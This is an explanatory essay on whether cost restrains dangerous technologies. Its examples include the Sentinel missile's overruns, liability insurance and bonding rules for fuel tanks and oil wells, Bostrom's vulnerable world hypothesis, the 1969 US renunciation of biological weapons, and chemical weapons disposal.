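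The Air Force concluded that extending the life of its Minuteman missiles would cost more than building a new missile. A speaker at a 2017 CSIS briefing explained that the Air Force fires four or five Minutemen a year in tests and would have had fewer than 450 left by 2035. Its analysis therefore assumed that an extension would also require a new missile, so the extension option included the cost of both. The result depended heavily on how many missiles the Air Force thought it needed. At four or five tests a year, needing 50 fewer would have put off the shortage by ten years or more.

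The $38 billion gap also predates most of the $63 billion rise in Sentinel's price since 2020. For the extension still to be more expensive, its own cost must have risen by more than roughly $25 billion, though the estimates may use different years' prices. That is possible, because much of the increase is in silos and launch centres that an extended Minuteman III would also use. But the official finding that extension would cost more now looks much less certain.

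The choice has become harder to reverse since 2015. After deciding to build a new missile, the Pentagon skipped the upgrades that would have kept the Minuteman III in service until 2043. Officials could then say that there was no realistic way to extend it beyond 2030, as the Carnegie Endowment recounts. Because Sentinel has been delayed, the Air Force may now operate some of the old missiles until 2050, 14 years longer than planned. Officials call this feasible, according to Arms Control Today's *GAO*, but admit that they don't know how well some of the ground electronics will age. This suggests that the 2030 deadline was less firm than officials made it sound, but it doesn't prove Fetter right, since a shrinking fleet is easier to sustain than a full one.

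### What keeps the money flowing

The money already spent on Sentinel is sunk, but it has changed the costs that can still be avoided. Each finished test or building reduces the cost of completing the programme, and each skipped Minuteman upgrade makes going back to Minuteman more expensive. The case for finishing Sentinel may therefore grow stronger every year, even for an analyst who ignores sunk costs. Outside observers can easily mistake this reasoning for a decision to continue because of the money already spent.

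Politics adds to the lock-in. In September 2020 the Air Force gave Northrop Grumman a $13.3 billion contract for Sentinel without a competing bid, according to the Federation of American Scientists, so it had no rival supplier to turn to when the price rose. The Air Force had chosen a new missile partly to keep missile manufacturers in business. In Congress, a group of senators known as the ICBM Coalition, mostly from states with missile bases, has supported the land-based force for years. The senators may sincerely believe in its military value, so their support is only weak evidence that jobs drive the spending.

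Congress has also set the minimum size of the force by law. Since the 2017 budget year it has required at least 400 land-based missiles on alert, and a recent defence act requires that they be spread across at least 450 silos. The silo requirement affects cost because silos account for much of Sentinel's overrun. A defence secretary who wanted to save money by building only 400 silos would need Congress to change the law.

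Few people in government have to consider the full cost. The Pentagon pays for missiles, submarines and bombers, while the Energy Department pays for the warheads, the laboratories and the submarines' reactors, and will account for $295 billion of the $946 billion. In Congress, the main defence spending bill excludes the Energy Department's nuclear weapons programmes and military construction, so it funds Sentinel's missile while other bills fund its warhead and much of its construction. Congress receives a regular ten-year total only because it passed a law requiring the Congressional Budget Office to calculate one.

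The United States has also responded to cost by deferring replacement. The Air Force intended the Minuteman III to serve for ten years and has operated it for more than fifty, according to GAO (2025). In any given year, repairing it again was usually cheaper than replacing it, and the United States treated its submarines and bombers in much the same way. Nearly all of these systems will now need refurbishment or replacement within two decades. Deferral helped keep nuclear spending low for years, but it was never a decision to give up any weapons. When the old systems finally wear out, officials pay for new ones rather than lose the weapons altogether.

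### Programmes that were cut short

Governments have sometimes stopped buying nuclear weapons systems partway through, which needs explaining if they pay whatever they think security requires. In *Sustaining the U.S. Nuclear Deterrent*, Gunzinger, Rehberg and Evans list the B-2 bomber and the Advanced Cruise Missile, both of which the United States bought in smaller numbers than planned, and a stealth bomber that it cancelled. They don't say how much cost contributed to these decisions. The B-2 is especially hard to interpret because the cuts came as the Cold War ended, when the aircraft was very expensive and the main threat was also disappearing. The Air Force still wanted a stealth bomber after cancelling that particular design, and it is now buying another, the B-21.

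When a government cancels a weapon, someone who holds this view can always reply that officials must not have thought it vital. The view can therefore be refuted only with evidence of what officials thought before the price rose. Such evidence exists for Sentinel. In a 2022 policy review, the Pentagon endorsed it and warned that any alternative "would increase risk and cost". The Pentagon stood by that judgement after the price rose by tens of billions of dollars. If officials had described another weapon in the same terms and then cancelled it over a similar increase, with no change in the threat, that would be good evidence against the view.

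It is also not always clear whose opinion of security counts. When Congress revived the naval cruise missile that the Biden administration had scrapped, the government paid for a weapon that the president had thought unnecessary.

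## The view that costs restrain only when the owner must pay them

On the view that costs restrain only when the owner must pay them, the size of a lifecycle cost matters less than who pays it. The US government can keep paying for Sentinel because taxpayers supply the money. A private company has no such backing, which might make it more careful about costs, but it can also go bankrupt and leave its unpaid costs to its neighbours or the state. If a company expects to be gone before its oil well has to be sealed, the $100,000 cost of sealing it gives the company little reason for caution.

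This view is easier to test than claims about arms races. American states have changed who pays for leaking fuel tanks and abandoned oil wells, and researchers have compared what owners did before and after.

### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call people "judgment proof" when they can't pay the damages a court orders. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analyzed how this affects safety. An owner with $30,000 will treat a possible liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, because either would take everything. The same reasoning applies to an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering building a nuclear power station, where an accident could cost billions.

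In the model, an owner spends x on care, and the chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. H is the harm an accident would do and A is the owner's assets. Under strict liability, which makes owners pay for any accident they cause, an owner who is neutral about risk chooses x to minimise

x + p(x)·min(H, A)

where min(H, A) is the smaller of the two. The best level of care for everyone affected minimises x + p(x)·H instead. The two are the same if the owner could pay for the whole harm. If not, the owner tends to spend too little, and an owner with very few assets spends nothing.

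Suppose an accident at a plant would do 100 million of harm and the owner has 5 million. The chance of an accident this year is 5%, and a precaution costing 1 million would cut it to 1%. The precaution would reduce the expected harm to society by 4 million, from 5 million to 1 million. But the owner can lose only 5 million, so the owner's expected loss would fall by just 0.2 million, from 0.25 million to 0.05 million, and the owner declines to spend the 1 million. An owner would need assets of more than 25 million to find the precaution worthwhile.

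The table shows expected costs in millions, including the cost of the precaution.

| | No precaution | With precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone affected | 5 | 2 |
| Owner without insurance | 0.25 | 1.05 |
| Owner with full insurance priced by risk | 5 | 2 |
| Owner with full insurance at a flat price of 5 | 5 | 6 |

Full insurance priced by risk reverses the owner's choice. To break even, an insurer must charge 5 million without the precaution and 1 million with it. The owner can now save 4 million in premiums by spending 1 million on the precaution, and so takes it.

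The owner would not buy this policy voluntarily, because insurance and the precaution together cost 2 million, while carrying on uninsured costs 0.25 million. Most of the premium would cover harm that the owner could not have paid for anyway. Shavell finds that owners who dislike risk may still buy insurance, but only if they have enough assets to lose.

Insurance also affects whether the owner runs the plant at all. Before counting these costs, an uninsured owner will run it for any profit above 0.25 million, while an insured owner needs at least 2 million. A plant that earns 1 million does more harm than good on average, but only an insured owner would close it.

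This assumes the insurer can see whether the owner has taken the precaution. If it can't, it has to charge every owner the same price, and an owner who spends 1 million on safety gets no reduction in its premium. Compulsory insurance can then make things worse. An owner with 60 million in assets would take the precaution if uninsured, because it would save 2.4 million, but would drop it once fully insured at a flat price. Insurers can check fairly easily that a plant has installed a safety device, but it is much harder to check how well the plant trains its operators.

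Courts can also use a negligence rule, under which owners pay only if they failed to take reasonable care. This gives owners a stronger incentive, since taking the precaution removes their liability. In the example, the wealth at which owners would take the precaution falls from 25 million to 20 million, but the owner with 5 million would still decline.

### Ways to make owners pay

Strict liability is simple because nobody has to set money aside before an accident, but for the same reason, the owner may have nothing left by the time a court decides who should pay. Shavell suggests extending liability to others who can control the owner's behaviour, such as a parent company, though this helps only if they have money of their own.

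A bond guarantees a fixed sum in advance. Oil companies on federal land can provide a surety bond, in which another firm promises to pay if they don't, or their own personal bond, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Federal Oil and Gas Bonding* (2026). Bonds often fail because governments set them too low. In its analysis of 2022 data, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen used a GAO estimate to assume an average bond of $2,122 per federal well. That is about 6% of a low clean-up cost of $35,000. The minimum is now $500,000 for all of a company's federal wells in one state, which would pay to clean up about 14 wells at that cost. Officials can ask for more if a company has a history of violations or its wells look unusually expensive to clean up.

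With a trust fund, the owner saves for the retirement cost while the technology is earning money, as reactor owners do for decommissioning. The fund can run short if the work costs more than expected, the investments do badly or the site closes early. Suppose disposal will cost 20 in year 40 and the fund earns 3% a year after inflation. Paying in about 0.27 a year would be enough, but if the site closed after 20 years, the fund would hold only about 7.

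Compulsory insurance works better than a trust fund for accidents, because an accident may happen before the owner has saved anything. But insurers can't easily see how much care an owner takes, and they may refuse to cover the riskiest owners or cap their payments well below the possible harm. A pooled state fund covers every owner, often for the same small fee. It pays for the clean-up as long as it has money, but it gives owners little reason to prevent accidents.

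Governments can instead require the precautions directly. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) argues that this often fails because agencies don't have the staff to monitor every firm, and that fines after an accident fail too because small firms declare bankruptcy. If insurance is compulsory, agencies can check that a firm has a policy, which is much easier than checking how it manages its equipment, and leave most of the inspection to insurers. The paper's evidence is from underground fuel tanks, where it finds that insurance reduced toxic releases.

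### Underground fuel tanks

Before 1990 nearly all underground tanks at American petrol stations were single-walled bare steel, which corrodes. Cleaning up a small leak typically cost $60,000 to $100,000 in the early to mid-1990s. Larger leaks could contaminate drinking water and cost more than a small station would ever earn. In 1988 the federal government began requiring tank owners to have $1 million of cover per accident, from either a private insurer or a state fund.

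Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds, paid for mainly by fuel taxes. Owners of such tanks typically paid about $100 a year for each one, whether it was new or decades old. By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax to rescue its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, so from July 1995 its tank owners had to buy private insurance.

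*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2009) used this difference to study whether private insurance prevents leaks, covering about 236,000 tanks in the three states from 1990 to 2003. Private premiums depended heavily on risk. In 2004 one large insurer had a base price of $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. It gave discounts for better leak detectors and corrosion protection, and charged more after a leak.

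| Leaks per 100 facilities per year | 1990–1994 | 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |

The number of leaks per 100 facilities fell by 1.53 more in Michigan than in Illinois, and the difference between Michigan and Indiana was even larger. Yin, Kunreuther and White calculate that Michigan avoided about 3,200 leaks over eight years, which would have cost roughly $400 million to clean up.

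The number of sites fell by about 61% in both Michigan and Illinois between 1990 and 2003, after allowing for new ones, so private insurance doesn't seem to have reduced it. But the sites that closed in Michigan had about 18 leaks per 100, compared with 10 in Illinois. Leaks also fell faster at Michigan sites that stayed open throughout, from 8.1 to 3.5 per 100, compared with 6.3 to 3.7 in Illinois. Each of these two differences accounts for about half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois. The study could not reliably identify who owned the sites, so it doesn't show whether small firms lost market share to large ones.

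The estimate of 3,200 leaks may be too high. Among sites that stayed open, Michigan's began with nearly twice as many tanks over 20 years old as Illinois's. Federal rules required owners everywhere to upgrade or close old tanks by the end of 1998, which would probably have reduced leaks more in Michigan even without private insurance. If Michigan's leaks had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, its rate would have been about 3.5 per 100 facilities. Insurance would then have prevented 0.94 leaks per 100 facilities rather than 1.53. That would still be a large effect, about 2,000 fewer leaks over the eight years.

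Privately insured owners may also have hidden more leaks to avoid higher premiums. The authors think this unlikely, because the fine for not reporting a leak was $11,000 a day and inspectors test the site whenever an owner removes a tank. A harder problem is that only one of the three states, Michigan, switched, so the study can't fully separate the effect of insurance from that of anything else that changed there after 1995. Repeating the study in the nine other states that had closed their funds to new claims by 2007 would be a good check.

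### The Texas bonding rule

When an oil or gas well stops producing, its operator is supposed to plug it so that it doesn't leak methane or contaminate groundwater. If the operator has disappeared or can't pay, the well is called orphaned. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every operator, rather than only some, to provide a bond or similar guarantee. Firms that sell these guarantees consider an operator's finances and safety record when setting the price, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019).

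Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied the effects of the bond rule. The rule took effect for each operator at its next yearly licence renewal, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state regulator assigned the renewal months, so operators couldn't delay the rule by choosing a later month. Boomhower could therefore compare the output of operators that already needed a bond with the output of similar operators that did not need one yet.

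The rule drove out many small operators. The *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* shows that 28% of the smallest fifth of operators left the industry in the year the rule took effect, up from about 17% the year before. The share stayed at 7% among the largest fifth. Oil and gas output fell by about 5% among the smallest 80% of operators. Most of this production moved to larger companies with better environmental records, though some high-cost production stopped.

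Environmental results improved too. The number of wells abandoned each month by operators leaving the business fell from about 16 to about 3. Violations of water protection rules fell by about a quarter. Blowouts (uncontrolled escapes of oil or gas) per active drilling rig fell by 69%. When Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison, the estimated fall in blowouts was 51%.

The evidence that small operators left is very strong, because exits jumped just as the rule took effect and did not jump in Louisiana. The evidence on violations and blowouts is weaker. It compares the years before and after the law passed, so other changes could have contributed, although Boomhower found that the other new state rules were mostly procedural. Half of the blowout records also lack the permit number needed to match them reliably to an operator. The figures for orphaned wells come from a 2014 list that leaves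 out wells the state had already plugged. Because the state had more time to plug the older wells, the list probably understates the improvement.

Boomhower puts the damage from an average orphaned well at about $120,000, nearly all of it from the risk to groundwater. At that value, 13 fewer orphaned wells a month would be worth about $19 million a year. The figure is very rough, because nobody knows how often orphaned wells contaminate water. It includes the cost of plugging, which can rise when the owner escapes it and the state has to do the work, because state crews rarely know what is down an old well. The regulator says that junk in the hole can multiply the expected cost by ten.

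### Abandoned wells today

Texas's list of abandoned wells nevertheless reached a record 12,345 in 2026, according to S&P Global's *US releases more funding to tackle growing inventory* (June 2026). Cowan (2026), in *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars as numbers, depths, and costs rise*, puts the cost of plugging the state's orphaned wells and cleaning up the sites at a record $202 million.

Part of the explanation is that bond amounts haven't kept up with costs. Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow* says that Texas set the amounts in the early 1990s and that they are now far below the plugging cost of $20,000 to $40,000 per well. Boomhower's results mostly come from the first few years after 2002, so they can be right even though the rule has become less effective since. They may also mean that a fairly small bond can have a large effect at first, because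 it forces the weakest operators to find someone willing to vouch for them.

Operators can also sell wells they no longer want. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, find that low-revenue wells are sold especially often and tend to go to firms with less revenue. NBER's summary of their work, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), reports that about 8% of wells in four large producing states change operators in a typical year. Five years after a sale, idle wells are 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than idle wells that were not sold. Wells sold by one small firm to another are roughly 13 points less likely to have been plugged than wells that large firms keep.

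Some of these sales may be innocent, since small firms may have lower running costs and be able to keep an old well going for longer. Wells sold to them are more likely to remain in production. But that doesn't explain why the idle wells go unplugged. Requiring a bond large enough to cover plugging, or holding the seller liable if the buyer went bankrupt, would remove much of the advantage of selling to a firm that can't pay. The second measure extends Shavell's suggestion about parent companies.

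The United States has an estimated 2.1 million abandoned and unplugged wells, and nearly a million more are still producing, according to NBER's summary. Far fewer are officially orphaned. High Country News' *Trump halts historic orphaned well-plugging program* cites an Interior Department estimate of about 157,000 documented orphaned wells. Oil-producing states estimated in 2021 that there may be another 310,000 to 800,000 in unknown locations, according to USGS's *Analysis of the United States Documented Unplugged Orphaned Oil and Gas Well* dataset.

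Taxpayers are now paying for some orphaned wells. A 2021 infrastructure law gave the federal government money to deal with them, according to the Department of the Interior's *Orphaned Wells Program FY 2025 Annual Report* (2025). In May 2026 the department issued new guidance for grants to states, and S&P Global reports that $2 billion is available. Divided among the 157,000 documented wells, that would be less than $13,000 each, while plugging a well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to NBER's summary.

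### Do these rules just favour large firms?

Small operators have good reason to dislike bonding rules, since a rule that costs a large company very little can put a small one out of business. In *Biden's War on America's Oil Industry*, an account sympathetic to offshore producers, Blackmon reports that many independent companies feared nobody would back the larger bonds the government wanted. Large firms sometimes support tougher rules. The Texas Oil and Gas Association helped draft a bill on plugging idle wells that the Cynthia and George Mitchell Foundation's *Bipartisan bill to cap unplugged Texas oil wells* described as a blow to small operators.

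Economists who favour making owners pay accept part of this objection. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) warns that minimum asset requirements may wrongly keep out firms with few assets. Shavell (1986) describes a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of harm but, because accidents are rare, causes only about $100,000 on average. An owner who could pay $100,000 ought to be able to run it. Requiring $2 million in assets would exclude some of these owners, whereas insurance would let them pay according to the risk.

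The usual reply is that small firms had an unfair advantage before, because other people were paying for their accidents. The Texas results mostly support this. According to the American Economic Association's account, the small drillers with the worst environmental records left the market, and those that remained improved their practices. Small firms gave up both good and bad wells. Among the smallest 60% of operators, about 13% of high-quality leases changed hands in the year the rule took effect, compared with 4% in the years around it. The new operators evidently thought those wells were worth running even with a bond.

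But issuers price a bond on the operator's ability to pay as well as its safety, so a careful firm with little money may have to pay more than a careless one with plenty. Some of the small Texas firms that left may have been safe, and Boomhower's figures can't show how many. Michigan had less of this problem because its insurers could base premiums on the age and design of each tank. A station with three tanks that met federal standards typically paid $1,000 to $3,000 a year, which may be why private insurance there improved safety without closing more stations.

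## The view that the cheapest technologies are the hardest to restrain

Bonds and compulsory insurance work for fuel tanks and oil wells because regulators can usually find out who owns them. They would be little use against a dangerous technology that anyone could build at home, because nobody would have a list of the owners and most owners would be too poor to pay for the harm they caused. People who think the cheapest technologies are the hardest to restrain see high cost as a safeguard, because it keeps the number of owners small. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, for example, and nine governments could conceivably agree on limits.

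Low cost also weakens the incentive to agree to limits. In Coe and Vaynman's model, when a weapon is cheap to acquire, cheating is more tempting and a deal is less valuable.

### Bostrom's "easy nukes"

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A nuclear bomb turned out to require several kilograms of material that is very difficult and expensive to produce. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), asked what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough.

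In Bostrom's story, Szilard tries to keep the discovery secret and fails. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he has to tell them why, which spreads the knowledge further. If the government bans nuclear physics, some physicists work out the reason. After explosions in a few cities, governments try to confiscate glass and batteries. They enforce the ban with paid informers, police raids and constant digital monitoring, in what Bostrom calls the optimistic version of the story.

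The argument assumes that states can't watch everyone closely enough to stop small groups, and that they have no reliable way of acting together when their vital security interests are at stake. It also assumes that human motives vary so much that a few people would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom calls this combination the "semi-anarchic default condition". He argues that while it lasts, a technology that is destructive enough and easy enough to use makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

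A simple formula shows how ease of use and destructiveness combine:

D = N × q × H

Here N is the number of people able to carry out an attack, q is the fraction of them who would do it, H is the number of deaths per attack and D is the expected total number of deaths. Fifteen per cent of the world's population is about 1.2 billion people. If one capable person in 100,000 would attack and each attack killed a million people, 1.2 billion deaths would require 120 million capable people. If a single attack could kill 1.2 billion, 100,000 capable people would be enough.

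Bostrom makes the same point with the example of five semi-skilled people working for a year. If such a team could produce only one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if it could produce a disease that killed billions, civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years.

Cost affects this calculation through N, though Bostrom's idea of ease covers skill and access to materials as well as money. Banning a cheap weapon may also disrupt more people's lives. A ban on glass, for example, would affect far more people than controls on plutonium do. Bostrom's more practical proposals try to keep access difficult without hindering useful work. For example, a small number of closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own machines. He leaves open whether a technology as bad as easy nukes remains to be discovered, but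 thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that none does.

### Why the United States gave up biological weapons

In 1963 Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist with a summer job at the US arms control agency, visited the Army's biological weapons centre at Fort Detrick. A colonel told him that the Army was making anthrax because it would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson recalls in Statecraft's interview *How to Ban Biological Weapons* that he soon saw this as a reason to stop. He reasoned that the United States, which could afford nuclear weapons, would benefit from keeping strategic weapons "so expensive that nobody could afford them but us".

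Adrian Fisher, the agency's deputy director, raised a similar concern in *Memorandum From the Deputy Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* (1966), which proposed policies to reduce the risk that American work on chemical and biological weapons would encourage other countries to acquire them. The agency had noticed worrying signs in Israel, Egypt, Iraq and Indonesia. It also complained that drafts by the Defense and State Departments, which were much more powerful than the agency, had given too little weight to the spread of these weapons.

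When Richard Nixon became president in 1969, Meselson began writing papers for his friend Henry Kissinger, the new national security adviser. In April, Meselson told senators, in testimony published as *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare*, that biological weapons were "useless and foolish" as major strategic threats between nuclear powers, because people would take days to fall ill and the disease would leave the attacked country's missiles intact for a counterattack. He thought the weapons offered more to small and poor countries without nuclear weapons.

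The government's own reviewers also saw little military value in biological weapons. In a summary for a meeting on 30 October, the staff of the National Security Council described biological agents as relatively inexpensive but unreliable and hard to control. The staff saw no clearly defined military use for lethal agents, and judged that keeping a full capability would do unacceptable political harm with no offsetting military advantage. All the agencies except the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported limiting the programme to defensive research. The president's science advisers had already recommended destroying the stocks, according to *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001).

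Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, disputes the view that the weapons were a failure and maintains that the American programme had produced usable ones. But even a usable weapon can add very little for a country that already has nuclear missiles.

On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons altogether, but he renounced only the first use of lethal and incapacitating chemical weapons and kept a stock for retaliation. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) required officials to stop using the term "chemical and biological warfare" and to treat the two programmes separately.

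Because the two programmes were treated separately, the decision is unlikely to have been about saving money. According to the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), the biological programme cost $36.4 million a year. That was well under a thousandth of American defence spending. The chemical programme was due to cost $172 million, including tear gas and herbicides for the Vietnam War, so a president looking for savings would have started there. Defensive research on biological weapons also continued, so ending the offensive work saved less than $36.4 million.

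It is harder to say how much officials worried about showing others a cheap route to mass killing. The National Security Council staff did not use this argument against any of the biological weapons options in their October summary. But according to later accounts, the memorandum prepared for Nixon gave two reasons for stopping: the United States had more reliable weapons for all its main military needs, and it could not work effectively against the spread of biological weapons while making its own.

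Meselson calls his argument about cost "unbeatable", but he is describing his own role about sixty years later. His account of the next decision also suggests that Nixon had other concerns. Officials disagreed about whether the ban should cover toxins, which are poisons made by living things that chemists can sometimes make too. Meselson wrote a paper in favour of banning all toxins, and Nixon agreed in February 1970. Kissinger later told Meselson that the only section that had mattered to Nixon was the one about the president's authority and credibility. It quoted a newspaper editorial's question about how Nixon could renounce nerve gas "only to accept botulism".

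The original decision was probably easy because the weapons had little military value, but public criticism made it urgent. Wampler writes that the Vietnam War had intensified anger over the weapons programmes and that the administration felt it had to respond. Fear of cheap weapons spreading helps explain why Nixon announced the decision publicly and supported a British draft treaty instead of quietly letting the stocks decay. The publicity also suited him. The day after the announcement, he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that his predecessor, Lyndon Johnson, could not have achieved as much.

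Biological weapons are an awkward case for the view that cheap technologies are the hardest to restrain. They are among the cheapest weapons of mass killing, yet the United States found them among the easiest to give up, perhaps partly because they were cheap. As a rich nuclear power, though, it had less to lose than almost any other country. Persuading other countries was harder. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union signed it while continuing a very large secret programme, which accidentally released anthrax at Sverdlovsk in 1979.

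The Soviet Union could have afforded almost any weapon, so the low price doesn't explain why it cheated. Mistrust may have contributed. The CIA had kept a small stock of biological agents and toxins in violation of Nixon's order, and Wampler thinks that revelations of this kind probably helped motivate the Soviet programme. But these revelations came out in 1975, so they can't explain why the Soviet Union ignored the treaty from the beginning.

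### Skills as an upkeep cost

The main objection to the view is that a technology with a low purchase price can still have a high lifecycle cost. Biological agents decay, so the Army had to keep replacing its stocks, but this accounted for only $1.5 million of the programme's $36.4 million annual cost. Running the pilot plant that produced the agents cost $5.5 million. The remaining $29.4 million, or 81% of the total, went on research, testing and development. The programme had only just come to fruition after 25 years when Nixon ended it, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology.

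Part of what a research team knows is tacit knowledge, practical skill that can't be fully written down and that people learn by working alongside someone who has it. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995, partly from interviews with American bomb designers, that nuclear weapons depend on this kind of knowledge. If design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented. A country could still develop them again, but the work would be more like inventing them than copying a plan.

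Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has made a related argument about biological weapons, drawing heavily on the American and Soviet programmes. In her account, success depends not only on equipment and written instructions but also on specialists who have long worked together and managers who let them share what they know. Secrecy makes sharing knowledge harder, because a government that hides a programme tends to keep its scientists apart.

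If this is right, a weapons team's salaries are as much a part of upkeep as spare parts. A government that stops paying them for ten years will still have the documents but may have nobody who can make full use of them. Events after 1969 are at least consistent with this. Davis reports that Western governments moved or retired people with technical knowledge of biological weapons, closed intelligence desks and cut budgets. Davis considers this a serious mistake because it left those governments slow to recognise other countries' programmes. But the loss of skills would also have made it harder for the United States to reverse its decision, which helps anyone who wants such a decision to last.

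The objection is most convincing for governments that want dependable weapons for decades. Someone who plans a single attack has nothing to maintain afterwards and may accept a high risk of failure. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group thought in 1969 that even a state with a limited modern industrial base could acquire crude weapons, and that a limited capability "need not be expensive". Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had plenty of money and some trained scientists, but its attempted biological attacks in the early 1990s caused no known deaths. That suggests skill matters even for crude weapons, though it is only one case.

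The anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 may be another example. Wampler cites a newspaper report that the powder closely resembled what the American military had made before 1969. The FBI later concluded that a scientist at the Army's defensive research institute at Fort Detrick had sent the letters, although a panel of outside scientists found that the laboratory evidence alone could not settle the question. If the FBI was right, the attacker had skills that a government had paid for over many years. Keeping a skilled team together therefore costs money and also creates a risk that its members will misuse what they know.

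### When laboratory upkeep is neglected

High-containment laboratories, which are built to study dangerous germs without letting them escape, also need constant upkeep. Staff have to keep the air flowing inwards, test the filters, sterilise the waste and practise for emergencies. Much of this work is necessary whether the laboratory is running one experiment or fifty, so its owner can't save much by doing less research.

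An owner can save money by putting off repairs, at least for a while. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus, which infects livestock, escaped from the Pirbright site in southern England. A publicly funded institute shared the site with a vaccine manufacturer. Official investigators concluded that the virus had probably leaked from old drainage pipes. The organisations involved had known for several years that the pipes needed work but had not agreed who would pay. The resulting outbreak cost farmers and taxpayers more than £100 million.

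Neglect can therefore either reduce or increase danger. A government that stops paying a weapons team gradually loses the ability to make the weapons, but a laboratory can keep working and become more dangerous after the government stops paying for its pipes and filters. High upkeep costs encourage restraint only if the owner responds by closing the laboratory, and an owner who expects the neighbours to suffer most of the harm has less reason to close it.

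### When the price falls quickly

If the argument about skills is right, a technology is cheap only when both the equipment and the skill to use it are cheap. Suppose the equipment for some harmful use costs 9 units and the necessary skill costs 10. If the price of the equipment falls by 89%, to 1, the total falls by only 42%, from 19 to 11. The total would fall much further if a machine or a commercial service could also supply the skill at low cost, as increasingly cheap AI might.

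If the full cost halved every year, and each halving doubled the number of people who could afford the technology, N in the formula above would grow about a thousandfold in ten years. An agreement among a few owners would work only near the beginning of that period. After that, governments would have to control whatever was still scarce, such as a specialised material or the services of a few suppliers, or watch people much more closely. If this view is right, attacks and accidents would also become more common, and smaller, poorer groups would cause more of them.

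The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom, he writes that he has yet to see a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking or financial crashes. He also worries that thinking about extreme and very unlikely cases leads to bad policy. The lack of data doesn't rule out a trend, but it means the view depends more on a thought experiment than on the historical record.

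If a dangerous technology and the skills it requires became cheap and stayed cheap for decades without intensive policing, yet neither the number of owners nor the harm they did rose, the view would be wrong about that technology. Biological weapons would come close to being such a case if they were as cheap as officials believed in 1969. A defender can plausibly reply that the necessary skills kept the true cost high. But a defender could say the same of any cheap technology that failed to spread, so a fair test would have to estimate the cost of the skills in advance.

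Another explanation, from Meselson, is that the main limit on the spread of biological weapons is the decision to have them at all. If so, governments' intentions matter more than the price. This is less reassuring about the few people in Bostrom's argument who would use such a weapon as soon as they could get one.

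## Whether governments know the full cost when they decide

A cost can restrain a government's decision only if the government foresees it when deciding. The view that upkeep pushes rivals towards limits depends heavily on this foresight. In the extension of Coe and Vaynman's model above, upkeep reduced the surplus needed for a deal from 3.2 to 1.8. If the state expected to pay only a quarter of the true cost, upkeep would reduce that surplus only to 2.8.

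The view that governments pay whatever they think security requires predicts a different sequence, in which officials start with a low estimate, commit themselves, and then pay whatever the final cost is. Sentinel fits this sequence, but the Air Force badly wanted the missile. Disposal is a useful second test because it produces no new weapon and because it comes last, when the original estimates have had the most time to go wrong.

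### Destroying the American chemical weapons

From 1917 through the 1960s, the US Army disposed of old chemical weapons by burning them in open pits, burying them or dumping them at sea, according to GAO's *Chemical Weapons and Materiel* (1997). An official ordering shells in 1950 who considered disposal at all would have budgeted for digging a pit or sinking an obsolete ship with the shells aboard.

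That changed after 1968, when 5,600 sheep died beside an Army test site in Utah. Under pressure from Congress, the Army admitted that it had been testing the nerve agent VX nearby and was storing chemical weapons in eight states, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *U.S. is destroying the last of its once-vast chemical weapons arsenal* (2023). The Army last dumped chemical munitions at sea in August 1970. A law passed that October required the Army to make chemical agents harmless before disposing of them, except in an emergency.

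Meanwhile the weapons were ageing. The Army declared the M55, a rocket filled with nerve agent, obsolete in 1982. Warren (1995), in *Chemical Weapons Disposal*, told Congress that the M55 leaked more than any other weapon in the stockpile and that leaks made it more likely to ignite during handling. Its propellant contains a stabiliser that breaks down over time, after which the rocket can ignite by itself. The Army could not predict how long the rockets would remain safe to store, and in late 1994 its most recent propellant samples were five years old.

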